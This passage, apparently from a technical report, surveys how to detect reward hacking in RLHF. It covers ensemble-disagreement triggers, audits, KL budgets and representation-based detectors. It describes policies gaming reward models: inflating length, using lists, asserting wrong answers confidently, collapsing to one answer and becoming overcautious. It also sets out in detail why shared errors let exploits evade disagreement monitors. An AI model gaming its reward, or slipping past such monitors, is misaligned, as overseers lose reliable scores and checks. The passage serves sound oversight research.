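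With more training between rounds, the original policy ran better, but the new policies did worse, probably because the labels covered a narrower range of behaviour. In one eight-million-step run, most of the comparisons were between clips of good running, whereas in a one-million-step run the labels covered the whole range from poor to good. A new policy starts by moving at random, and a reward model with few labels on poor or mediocre movement can't guide it towards running.

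A second experiment used a simple world with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in one of them. The original policies rarely left that room, so the reward model had few labels for the other. Single reward models sometimes gave falsely high scores there, and many new policies pursued those scores and earned almost no true reward. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward models, the falsely high scores came down and every new policy did at least as well as the original. The original policies performed about the same with one reward model or five, so their performance would not have revealed the difference.

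Both tasks are very simple, and the harm from longer training between rounds didn't appear clearly in the simple grid worlds. A fresh language-model policy also starts from sensible responses instead of random movement, so it depends less on labels for terrible behaviour. During training, it still produces responses that the latest policy no longer writes. This may be another reason pooled preferences worked so well for Wolf and colleagues, who restarted the policy in every round and kept the labels on its early responses.

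Training a full-sized policy for every new version would be expensive. Testing with a smaller policy or a shorter run costs less but can miss problems. The counselling policy's benchmark score rose before it fell, so a developer who stopped the test at the peak would have approved the reward model. The developer should also train a comparison policy in the same way on the old version, with several random seeds for each, because individual runs vary.

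A reward model that fails this test may still be good enough to continue training the current policy for a while, if its scores match human labels on current behaviour. It shouldn't be used to restart the policy or to train a different one. The exploits that the fresh policy found are good candidates for the next round of labelling, since the fixed cases didn't cover those mistakes.

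## Why variance can stay low when the model is wrong

A trigger based on ensemble disagreement fires only when the members' predictions diverge. If every member makes the same mistake, their predictions still agree, and the policy can exploit the mistake without setting off the trigger. How much of the error goes undetected depends on how strongly the members' errors are correlated.

### Correlated errors

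Suppose K reward models score a response, and member k's score is the true quality plus an error eₖ. Across responses, each member's error has mean zero and variance s, and any two members' errors have correlation r. Subtracting one member's score from another's cancels the true quality, so

E[(eⱼ − eₖ)²] = s + s − 2rs = 2s(1 − r).

The variance of K scores (dividing by K − 1) is half the average squared difference between the two scores in each pair, so the expected disagreement is s(1 − r).

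The policy usually trains on the average score, whose error is the average of the eₖ. Squaring that average gives K variances and K(K − 1) covariances:

E[ē²] = (Ks + K(K − 1)rs) / K² = s(r + (1 − r)/K).

With s = 1 and K = 5:

| Correlation r | Expected disagreement | Squared error of the average | Equivalent number of independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.7 |
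| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 1.1 |

The ensemble with r = 0.9 has one ninth the disagreement of the ensemble with r = 0.1 but more than three times the squared error. The last column is K/(1 + (K − 1)r), the number of models with independent errors whose average would be equally accurate. Adding members hardly reduces the error when r is high. An ensemble of a thousand members with r = 0.9 would still have a squared error of 0.90.

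If r stays constant during training, disagreement and error rise together, so disagreement can serve as a retraining trigger. But if r rises, error can grow while disagreement stays the same. For example, if s doubles from 1 to 2 while r goes from 0.5 to 0.75, disagreement stays at 0.50, but the squared error of the average rises from 0.60 to 1.60. A shared bias has the same effect. If every member overrates the policy's responses by b, the squared error rises by b² and disagreement doesn't change.

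Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no statistic computed from the scores alone can detect an error that all the reward models share. If five reward models all give a summary 2.0, the summary may deserve 2.0, or it may deserve 0.5 and all five overrate it by 1.5. The scores are the same in both cases, so any statistic computed from them is too. Telling the cases apart requires outside evidence about quality or an assumption about how the errors behave.

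### Exploits that every member rewards

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for shared mistakes in the reward models described earlier. They built two kinds of five-member ensemble. In one, the members had different pretraining seeds. In the other, the members shared a pretrained model and differed only in their fine-tuning seeds.

Ensembles worked better when their members had different pretraining seeds. When reward models chose the best of several sampled summaries, the chosen summaries beat ordinary ones 90% of the time with different pretraining seeds, 87.3% with different fine-tuning seeds and 85.3% with a single model. In reinforcement learning, quality as scored by a larger reward model fell most often for policies trained on single reward models. With ensembles that had different pretraining seeds, it fell only when the members were the smallest models. The method of combining the members'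 scores made little difference.

That larger model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. Scores from a separate language model that was not trained on those labels showed more decline, which suggests that some errors came from the data and also affected the larger model.

The researchers then compared the trained policies' outputs with the labelled responses:

- **Lists.** About 8% of the labelled chatbot answers were lists, whether annotators had preferred or rejected them. After training, about half the answers were lists, both for the ensemble and for three of its five members used alone.
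- **Length and copying.** Annotators slightly preferred longer summaries and summaries that copied more of the source. Training on the ensemble doubled both the length and the longest copied sequence.
- **Missing numbers.** When the reward was factual consistency, summaries became shorter and lost most of their specific figures. This happened with every member.

Disagreement rose overall in the summarisation runs, so a retraining trigger based on it might still have fired. But an annotator who then labelled the responses with the most disagreement could easily have missed the tricks that all ensemble members rewarded. A more direct sign of such tricks is a surface feature, such as lists, that becomes far more common in the policy's outputs than in the labelled data.

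According to Eisenstein and colleagues, the failure occurs because the policy can move into regions where all ensemble members extrapolate in the same way. Members tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad responses, and these regions are far from it. This contradicts an assumption behind some methods that penalise disagreement. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024), for example, assumes that well-trained reward models are very uncertain about responses unlike their training data.

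Using models from different developers doesn't necessarily prevent shared exploits. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on mathematics problems, with rewards from language models that judged whether each solution was correct. With one judge, accuracy rose and then collapsed while the reward kept increasing. One trick the policy learned was to assert that its wrong answer was "the only logical conclusion". Averaging the scores of four judges from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. The policy had learned templates for wrong solutions that most of the judges accepted.

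### How optimisation finds shared errors

Optimisation makes the problem worse because the policy doesn't sample errors at random. Afrin and Shihab analyse a simple case in which the policy writes N responses and the ensemble's average score picks the winner. For normally distributed errors, the winner's score overstates its quality by at most

√(2v ln N)

on average, where v is the squared error of the average from the table above. (An offset common to all responses to a prompt would be added to this, but it can't change which response wins.) With 16 responses, the limit is 1.2 for r = 0.1 and 2.3 for r = 0.9. With 1,000 responses, the limits rise to 2.0 and 3.6. The guarantee doesn't extend to reinforcement learning in general, because a policy that adapts to the scores can change the distribution of the errors.

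Most of the overstatement comes from the shared part of the error, because averaging cancels much of the rest. If the errors are normally distributed, the shared part accounts for a fraction r/(r + (1 − r)/K) of the winner's expected overstatement. With five members (K = 5) and half of each member's error variance shared (r = 0.5), that fraction is 83%.

Disagreement can't be used to detect this selection, because with normal errors of this kind, the spread among members is statistically independent of their average. The winning response has the same expected disagreement as a response drawn at random, even if it is badly overrated.

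The result changes if the policy trains on one member and the others only monitor it. Suppose r = 0.5 and the policy finds responses that the training member overrates by three standard deviations. The other four overrate them by 1.5 on average, and expected disagreement rises from 0.50 to 0.90. Eisenstein and colleagues measured something close to this, since their comparison included the reward model that trained the policy. A developer may have to choose between a reward that is harder to exploit and a more sensitive trigger. But with r = 0.9, disagreement would rise only from 0.10 to 0.12, so keeping members out of training helps little if they are nearly identical.

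Penalising disagreement increases the selection for shared errors. A common penalised reward is the average score minus λ times the variance across members (dividing by K). Take λ = 0.5 and two tricks:

- One trick makes a single member overrate a response by 5 and leaves the other four correct. The average rises by 1 and the variance is 4, so the penalised reward falls by 1.
- The other makes all five members overrate a response by 1. The average rises by 1 and the variance is 0, so the penalised reward rises by 1.

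Without the penalty, the policy would gain equally from both tricks. With the penalty, it gains only from the shared one. Rewarding the policy with the lowest of the five scores has a similar effect. The penalty still helps somewhat by removing the first trick, but a developer who uses disagreement as both a penalty and a trigger trains the policy to avoid setting off the trigger.

Afrin and Shihab also tested several ways of combining scores on real models. A very small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 mathematics problems, and five public reward models scored them. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct solution. Choosing the solution with the highest average score gave a correct answer for 12 problems, and using the penalised score gave 13, which is no real difference. Using the best single reward model gave nine.

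### How correlated real models are

Estimates of r for trained reward models are rare. In another test, Afrin and Shihab found that an ensemble of four reward models from three families was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. They measured errors against another learned model instead of human judgements. Noise in that reference looks like an error shared by all members, so the true number may be higher than 1.5.

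More evidence comes from language models used as judges without being trained as reward models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared judges' mistakes on pairs of responses with known preferences. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) and *SynthAVE* (2026) made similar measurements on other labelling tasks.

| Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent number of independent judges |
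|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues: 5 small open models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*: 9 judges | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: 21 judges | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The three frontier models in the second row were each right on 91% to 93% of cases, but they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In the nine-judge test, all nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, and a disagreement trigger can't detect these shared errors. If the judges' errors had been independent, there would have been fewer than one such item.

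A drop in the average correlation among an ensemble's judges can also mislead a developer into thinking the ensemble has improved. Hossain and colleagues found that when a trick fools only some of the judges, the measured correlation can fall while majority decisions become less reliable.

### Confident predictions

Safety models can hide disagreement in the same way as the preference probabilities described earlier. A safety model first computes a logit, which can be any number, and then turns it into a probability with σ. Logits of 6 and 10 differ by only 0.0024 in probability. For small differences in logits,

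Var(p) ≈ [p(1 − p)]² × Var(logit),

so the variance of probabilities shrinks quickly as p approaches 0 or 1.

Disagreement can therefore fall as the policy moves away from the labelled data. Suppose three linear heads assign a reply logits of −0.6, −0.8 and −1.0, which correspond to probabilities of being unsafe between 0.27 and 0.35. The policy then learns to write replies in which the same features are ten times as strong. The logits become −6, −8 and −10, and all three probabilities are below 0.003. The variance of the logits has risen a hundredfold, but the variance of the probabilities has fallen from 0.0012 to about 0.000001. If the new replies are dangerous, all three heads misclassify them while giving nearly identical probabilities.

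Plotting the variance of the logits beside the variance of the probabilities would reveal this. The warning sign is logit variance rising while probability variance falls and more predictions approach 0 or 1. Logits also vary widely on obviously harmless replies, so this pattern is a better reason to label a few confident predictions than to retrain.

### Changed standards

When people's standards change but the policy's behaviour doesn't, none of these statistics changes. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) demonstrates this on 1.37 million loans made between 2008 and 2018. The study trained a simple model on the 2008 loans to predict defaults, then monitored four statistics, including the entropy of the predictions, on loans from later years. Reversing the recorded outcomes of up to a quarter of the loans, while changing nothing else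 about them, left every statistic exactly the same in all ten later years.

This result was certain in advance because none of the statistics uses the outcomes. A developer can detect a changed standard by mixing some old cases into each labelling round and counting how often the new labels contradict the old ones. Annotators sometimes contradict earlier labels by chance, so an increase over the usual rate suggests that the standard has changed, especially if most contradictions go in one direction.

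### States the policy never visits

A trigger monitors only what the policy does in training. If a robot never goes near a staircase, the safety model's predictions about staircases don't affect the measured disagreement, even if they are wrong. Disagreement can stay low throughout training, and the robot can still fall when someone uses it in a building with stairs. The blocker in Road Runner worked for millions of frames before the agent found a situation where it failed.

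A policy may also avoid good behaviour because of a few unlucky labels. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, study methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. In their example, the best of three possible responses is rare in the preference data. With probability at least 10%, chance labels make it look bad, and training moves a policy that was already the best available away from that response. If a reward model made this kind of mistake, it could go unnoticed, like the overestimates of danger described earlier.

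Both problems show up as a difference between what the policy does in training and what it will encounter in use. A developer can keep a fixed set of inputs that training rarely produces, such as users' prompts from earlier products, known attacks, and outputs from older versions of the policy, and run the ensemble on it. High disagreement on this set shows a gap in the labels that the training statistic would miss. Low disagreement is less informative, for the reasons already given.

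### A policy that settles on one answer

Outcome dispersion can fall because the policy has mastered its task or because it has settled on a single exploit. Experiments that reward the policy for agreeing with itself show how extreme the second case can be. In these experiments, the policy answers each question several times, and every answer that matches the most common one gets a reward of 1, whether or not it is correct.

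*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model trained this way on science questions. By step 846, it gave the final answer "0" to unrelated problems, including one where it had correctly calculated in its reasoning that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose. All its attempts ended in "0", so each got the full reward and dispersion was zero. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a model trained on multiple-choice questions came to favour the same letter for every question, with an accuracy of 12%.

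*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of reward drives the probability of the policy's likeliest answer towards 1, even if that answer is wrong. Sampling more answers doesn't help. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if a question has two possible answers and the policy gives the right one 40% of the time, the majority of 100 attempts has at least an 86% chance of being wrong. That chance approaches 100% with more attempts. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), models collapsed sooner with 16 or more attempts per question.

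These policies are an extreme case because they were rewarded for low dispersion. A reward model trained on human labels doesn't directly reward uniformity, but a policy can still converge on whatever the reward model scores highest, as the story-writing model did with the word "galactic". Recovery may then be slow because the policy learns little from rewards that hardly vary.

Comparing responses across prompts helps distinguish mastery from collapse. A policy that has mastered arithmetic gives the same answer each time it sees a given problem but different answers to different problems, whereas a collapsed policy gives the same answer, such as "0", to all of them. For open-ended text, a developer can count how often openings, phrases and formats recur across unrelated prompts.

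### Rare cases in a large average

Disagreement can be high on exactly the right cases and still have no visible effect on the average. Suppose a batch has 10,000 replies. On 9,980 of them the disagreement is 0.01, and on 20 replies about a new drug it is 0.08. The average is

(9,980 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.08) / 10,000 = 0.01014.

The rise of 0.00014 is about 1/36 of the 0.005 standard deviation in the earlier control-limit example, so neither a control limit nor a CUSUM would detect it.

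A high enough quantile would detect the 20 replies. They make up 0.2% of the batch, so the 99.9th percentile is 0.08 instead of 0.01. The 99th percentile is still 0.01, so the developer has to decide in advance how rare a problem the trigger should catch. Sample size limits that choice, because a sample of 1,000 replies would contain two of the 20 on average, and about one sample in eight would contain none.

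Extreme quantiles vary a lot between batches, so counting the replies above a fixed level may be easier. If five replies in 10,000 usually exceed 0.05, the standard deviation of that count is about 2.2, so a count of 25 is far outside the normal range. A developer can also compute the average separately for each topic, so that a rise on medical questions would show up well before it affected the total. These methods don't find rare cases on which the members share an error.

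### Alarms caused by label noise

The opposite failure is high variance that raises an alarm when the scoring model is already as good as its labels allow. In theory, the variance of p across an ensemble excludes label noise, but each member learns from a limited number of noisy labels, so some of the noise ends up in its predictions.

Suppose each ensemble member has learned about a kind of reply from its own 25 labels, and a fraction p of annotators would call such replies unsafe. If the member predicts the fraction it observed, the variance of its prediction is p(1 − p)/25. This is 0.01 for jokes that half of all annotators find cruel and 0.0008 for recipes that 2% would call unsafe. A policy that starts telling more such jokes will therefore raise the average disagreement, even though the labels cover jokes and recipes equally well. Halving the variance for jokes would take 25 more labels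 per member, and the predictions would still be about 0.5.

Annotators disagree often enough for this to matter. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts their typical agreement at 60% to 75% in work on language models. To check an alarm, a developer can have several people label the same few replies. If their labels split about as the ensemble predicts, more labels won't help much, and the developer may need to give annotators clearer instructions.

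Ordinary changes in the inputs can also cause alarms, and in a long training run the alarms may never stop. In the loan study, all four statistics had passed their thresholds by 2012, before the researchers altered anything, because borrowers and lending standards had changed since 2008. The alarms continued every year until 2018. The old model may well have needed retraining in 2012, but an alarm that is always on can't show when the next problem begins.

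### Where variance does track error

The best results for variance come from Coste and colleagues. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and used a much larger reward model to supply the labels and judge the results. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the labels to simulate human disagreement.

They first used the reward models to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses. With noisy labels, quality eventually fell when they used the average score, but not when they subtracted a variance penalty or used the lowest score. In reinforcement learning, both of these methods reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) prevented it. With a single reward model, the KL penalty had to be 20 times as strong, which noticeably reduced performance.

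Variance must have tracked a good part of the error here, or penalising it wouldn't have helped. But the experiment's design favoured this method. One model supplied all the labels, so no consistent human bias could mislead every ensemble member, and the added noise was random. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences, trained for longer at each penalty strength, and reached more negative conclusions.

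Random variation between reward models is still worth removing. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, trained ten reward models with the same data and settings and found that they gave one correct answer about Superman's creators widely different scores. They prove that limiting the policy's movement more strictly where the variance is high makes it less likely to end up worse than the starting policy. In a simulation, this reduced the standard deviation of the policy's true reward from 0.13 to 0.04 and left the average unchanged. The proof assumes that each score equals the true reward plus a random error centred on zero, so it does not cover bias that the models share.

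*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that if two reward functions are close on the starting model's responses, policies trained on them earn similar rewards. Averaging an ensemble therefore limits the damage to the extent that it brings the reward closer to the true reward, and it can do this only for errors that cancel across the ensemble's members.

Variance is thus most useful early in a run, when labels are few and the ensemble members' mistakes are mostly due to chance, and least useful after long optimisation against the same ensemble. Gleave and Irving measured a weak correlation on stored summaries, so variance can be a poor signal even without optimisation.

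### Changing the ensemble

A developer can't remove shared errors by adding more models of the same kind, but some changes do reduce r:

- **Different pretraining.** This has the most direct support, from Eisenstein and colleagues. Starting from existing models by different developers is cheaper than pretraining several. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between families. Hossain and colleagues found no such advantage on one of their two main datasets, so it is worth measuring before relying on it.
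- **Different strengths.** Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six frontier models, and the equivalent number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The average correlation between a frontier model and a small one was only 0.07. The small models were right just 66% of the time, yet the majority vote became slightly more accurate. For a trigger, weak members could also cause more false alarms, because they disagree with the strong ones on many cases that the strong ones get right.
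- **Separate adapters.** *UMM-RM* (2025) cites earlier work in which ensembles with a low-rank adapter for each member resisted exploitation better than ensembles of linear heads. This fits the limits of a shared backbone described earlier.
- **Different labels.** Members trained on the same labels all learn from the same accidental mistakes. If each member instead trains on a random resample of the data, a given label is missing from about 37% of the samples, so members can disagree about cases that depend on a single label. Each member then learns from fewer distinct examples, and Coste and colleagues rejected training on less data because it made the reward models worse. Resampling also can't remove a bias that most annotators share.

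Changing only the random seed does little to make errors more independent. When Hossain and colleagues added a second copy of a trained judge with a different seed, the equivalent number of independent judges rose by 0.11. Giving the same model a new prompt didn't make errors more independent on their main dataset. If the budget allows only one extra ensemble member for monitoring, the best choice is probably a model with different pretraining that never supplies rewards to the policy.

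## Checks that do not rely on the model's own variance

An ensemble can't reveal a mistake that all its members share, so a developer also needs evidence from outside the ensemble. Audit labels provide the most direct evidence. Other checks need no new labels, but they measure things that only tend to accompany error, such as how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

### How many audit labels to collect

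Suppose a safety model is wrong on a fraction p of the policy's current replies. The chance that n random replies contain no mistake is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the true error rate is 1%, the chance of finding no mistakes in 300 random replies is about 4.9%. A developer who checks 300 random replies and finds no mistakes can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. For n replies without a mistake, the upper bound is roughly 3/n, so showing that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 replies without a mistake.

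One mistake among the 300 labels raises the bound to 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%. Requiring no mistakes is strict, because a model with a true error rate of 0.5% would pass only 22% of the time. A sample of 630 labels can include up to two mistakes and still keep the bound at 1%, and the same model would pass 39% of the time.

These figures hold for one audit of one version of the policy. A model with an error rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of passing each 300-label audit, but over 20 audits it has a 63% chance of passing at least once. A developer who keeps auditing until a sample comes out clean will approve bad models quite often. To keep the overall chance at 5%, the developer can allow each of the 20 audits only a twentieth of that, or 0.25%, which takes about 600 clean labels per audit instead of 300. The developer should also fix the sample size in advance rather than adding labels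 until the result looks acceptable.

Pooling the audits doesn't tighten the bound for the current policy. Twenty clean audits of 300 labels each put the average error rate over the run below 0.05%, but only the last 300 labels come from the current policy, so its bound is still 1%.

### Rare harms

Random audits provide very little information about the share of dangerous replies that a safety model misses. If 1% of replies are dangerous, a random sample of 300 contains about three of them. To show that the model misses fewer than 10% of dangerous replies, auditors need about 30 dangerous replies with no misses, so they must label about 3,000 random replies.

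Annotators' mistakes also matter more when harms are rare. Among 30,000 replies with a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, about three are harmful. If annotators wrongly flag one harmless reply in 1,000, they will also flag about 30 harmless ones, so a second person has to check every flagged reply.

A targeted audit samples more heavily where harm is likely. Suppose 2% of replies concern medicines, weapons or self-harm. If 600 random replies from this group contain no missed harm, the group's rate is below 0.5%, so its missed harms make up at most 1 in 10,000 of all replies. A clean random sample of 30,000 from all replies would give the same bound, but the targeted audit matches it only if missed harms are very rare in the other 98%. A clean sample of 300 from the rest would show only that the rate there is below 1%.

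Developers can also pay people to attack the policy by writing prompts designed to get dangerous replies. This can show that a failure exists, but not how often ordinary users would encounter it.

### Auditing a reward model

A reward model's accuracy on preferences is never close to 100%, so an audit has to detect a drop from an imperfect baseline. With 300 labelled pairs and 70% accuracy, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way. Reliably detecting a drop from 70% to 65% takes about 1,400 pairs in each of the two audits being compared.

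Accuracy can also fall because the comparisons have become harder. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) tested one reward model on three sets of human comparisons. Accuracy was 74% on responses from early models, 70% on responses that a reward model had picked as the best of several, and 67% on responses from policies already trained by reinforcement learning. The paper attributes the fall to the difficulty of telling good responses apart.

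A more direct test is to have people compare the current policy with an earlier snapshot, then check whether they prefer the current one as often as the reward model predicts. Suppose the reward model gives the current policy an average 88% chance of being preferred, but people prefer it in 65% of 300 comparisons. The margin of error is again about 5 points, so the reward model is clearly overestimating the improvement. The Anthropic researchers ran such comparisons and found that people's preferences didn't match the reward model's predictions, although the policies improved a lot.

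### A distance budget

A developer can measure how far the policy has moved without any labels. The KL divergence from the starting policy π₁ is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₁(y|x)) over responses y sampled from the current policy π. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how true quality depends on this distance. They used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then trained policies on the smaller models' scores. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward after reinforcement learning closely followed

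R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where R = 0 for the starting policy. The constants a and b depend on the reward model and its training data. Setting the slope a − b log d − b to zero gives the peak:

d = exp(a/b − 1).

With the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.5, the true reward peaks at 1.36 when d = e, or a KL of about 7.4. It falls back to its starting value at a KL of about 55.

The curve is fairly flat near its peak. Stopping at half the best KL gives up 5% of the maximum gain, and stopping at twice the best KL gives up 8%. The location of the peak, however, is very sensitive to a/b. If the ratio is 2.5 instead of 2, the best KL is 20, and if it is 1.5, the best KL is 2.7. A developer therefore needs good estimates of both constants. Dividing the formula by d gives R/d = a − b log d, a straight line in log d, so human comparisons at several distances in an earlier run are enough to fit it.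 (The formula fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.)

Some results make a budget easier to reuse. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best true reward at almost the same KL. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so policies could be optimised further against them. A KL penalty made the true reward level off earlier but didn't improve it at a given KL, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that the KL penalty result may depend on their training settings.

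They also extend the formula to repeated retraining. If a policy travels a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model trained on fresh labels for each stage, the predicted true reward is b × d × log k higher than with a single reward model. In the example, the gain from one reward model has vanished at d = 7.4, but four stages over the same distance would give a gain of 5.1. This assumes that a and b stay the same and that distances add up across stages. The prediction is probably too optimistic, since most of the methods Wolf and colleagues tested gained little after the third round. Still, it suggests measuring the budget from the policy that supplied the latest labels and resetting it after each relabelling.

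### KL as a warning

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) supports the shape of the curve. It fitted the same formula to methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. When GPT-4-judged win rates were used as the true reward, the formula had half the error of a quadratic function of KL. Correcting for response length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but didn't prevent overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

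KL is less useful for detecting a particular exploit, because it treats every change in the text alike. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, severe overoptimisation often occurs even under strict KL limits, since a policy can adopt a flattering tone without increasing KL much. For example, suppose the share of replies beginning with "Okay" in Baldo and colleagues' counselling chatbot rose from 20% (an invented figure) to 60%. That change alone would add only 0.38 to the KL, while harmless rewording throughout a long reply could add much more.

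A budget set for one training method also doesn't apply to another. Picking the best of n responses has a KL of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for n = 1,000. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than this to produce the same improvement or the same damage. A developer should therefore use the budget to decide when the next audit is due, not as evidence that the reward model still works.

### A second reward model on separate labels

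The Anthropic researchers also adapted the usual split between training and test data by dividing their human comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They trained the policy on the first model's scores and used the second model only for monitoring. The two models' scores agreed closely early in training, but the second model eventually gave lower scores because the policy had learned to exploit mistakes specific to the first. They repeated this with policies and reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found that larger reward models were more robust.

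To use the gap as a warning, the developer subtracts each model's average score for the starting policy, so both begin at zero, and puts the scores on the same scale. Suppose the first model later scores the current policy at 2.0 and the second scores it at 1.2. The gap of 0.8 is a minimum estimate of how much the first model overrates the policy. The developer can track this gap with a CUSUM.

The gap shows only the errors that the two models don't share. For errors with correlation r, as in the earlier ensemble example, an overstatement of e by the first model produces an expected gap of only

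(1 − r)e.

With r = 0.5, the gap is half the true overstatement. With r = 0.9, it is only a tenth, so a gap of 0.3 corresponds to an overstatement of 3. Anthropic trained its two models on halves of the same dataset, and the researchers acknowledge that both could fail in the same way. Using labels from different annotators would probably reduce the shared errors, as different pretraining does for ensembles.

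Splitting the labels also weakens the model that trains the policy. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, so a developer with 3,000 comparisons shouldn't split them in half.

The same experiments suggest another check, which needs only one reward model. For each type of prompt, the researchers compared the policy's scores with those of the labelled responses. The policy scored within the usual range on helpfulness, but on harmlessness it scored near the top of the range, where there were few labels, and it had become overcautious. Early policies recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. A developer can track the share of responses that score above, say, the 99th percentile of the labelled ones. If that share is high, the policy depends on scores in a range where people have labelled few responses.

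### Detectors based on representations

Detectors that monitor only the inputs, such as the novelty counts in RLSF, have difficulty separating harmful changes in the policy's behaviour from harmless ones. Monitoring the reward model's internal representation of each response may work better, if that representation discards details that don't affect people's preferences.

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, trained a reward model to do this. InfoRM compresses each response into a list of numbers before scoring it. Training rewards the model for predicting preferences correctly and penalises it for keeping other information about the text. The researchers noticed that responses which exploited the reward lay far from the starting policy's responses in this compressed space. They measure the distance with the Cluster Separation Index (CSI):

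1. Group the current policy's responses into clusters and find the centre of each.
2. Measure the distance from each centre to the nearest response of the starting policy.
3. Multiply each distance by the number of responses in the cluster, and add up the results.

Suppose 100 responses form one cluster at a distance of 0.5, so the CSI is 50. If ten of them later form a separate cluster at a distance of 8, the CSI rises to 90 × 0.5 + 10 × 8 = 125. The index grows with the number of responses, so every measurement should use the same number.

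In an experiment with a conventional reward model, the CSI rose abruptly between training steps 600 and 700, as outliers appeared, and stayed high. It stayed much lower when InfoRM supplied the reward. The index has to use InfoRM's representation in both cases, because the researchers found only a weak link between outliers and exploits in ordinary reward models. They also say the index reacts with some delay, and they tested only models with up to seven billion parameters.

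Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced the clusters with a distance for each response:

D(s) = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)).

Here s is the response's representation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the starting policy's representations. This Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the starting policy's representations varied little. Suppose the representation has two independent components with mean zero and standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A response at (1, 0) has D = 1, while one at (0, 1) has D = 10.

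If the starting representations follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives each response a p-value. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of current responses with a p-value below a limit such as 0.01. Under the normality assumption, about 1% of the starting policy's responses fall below that limit. In a sample of 1,000, a share above 2% would be more than three standard deviations above the expected 1%. Real representations may not be normally distributed, so the developer should measure the usual share on starting-policy responses that weren't used to calculate μ and Σ.

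Across four language models and 15 datasets, exploitative responses had much larger distances than normal ones, while other responses from the trained policies stayed close to the starting policy's. This is encouraging because most methods for detecting change also react to improvement. But GPT-4 labeled which responses were exploitative, and in the 2024 work its instructions listed familiar signs such as excessive caution and repetition, so the results don't show that the distance would detect an unfamiliar exploit.

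Miao and colleagues also subtract the distance from the reward during training. In one comparison on harmlessness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with this penalty 39.2% of the time and the policy trained without it 16.3%, with ties for the rest. But a developer who uses the penalty can no longer use the distance as an independent warning.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes two other checks. Evaluator Stress Tests change a response's formatting in one copy and damage its meaning in another, then compare how much each change affects the score. If the formatting change affects the score more, the policy is probably exploiting the reward model. Energy-loss tracking monitors the size of the numbers in the policy's final layer. This size falls sharply when the policy starts to ignore the prompt and use a template. Tracking it takes almost no extra computation.

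### Conformal warnings for robots

The detectors described so far give no guarantee about how many failures they miss. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) provides such a guarantee for robots, under a strict assumption. A person watches a robot's policy and stops each run when it first becomes unsafe. The warning system then raises an alarm if the robot comes within a set distance of any state where the person stopped a run.

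Conformal prediction is a way to choose that distance from ranks. Give each of the N flagged states a score, in essence its distance to the nearest other flagged state. If the next unsafe state comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the N + 1. The chance that it doesn't exceed the kth smallest of the existing scores is therefore at least k/(N + 1). To miss at most a fraction ε of unsafe runs, the method uses

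k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

With 25 flagged states and ε = 10%, k is 24, and the alarm catches at least 24/26, or 92%, of future unsafe states on average. With 25 examples, the method can guarantee a miss rate no lower than 1/26, or 3.8%, unless it raises the alarm on every state. Guaranteeing 1% takes 99 examples. The method doesn't limit false alarms, which depend on how well the distance measure separates safe states from unsafe ones.

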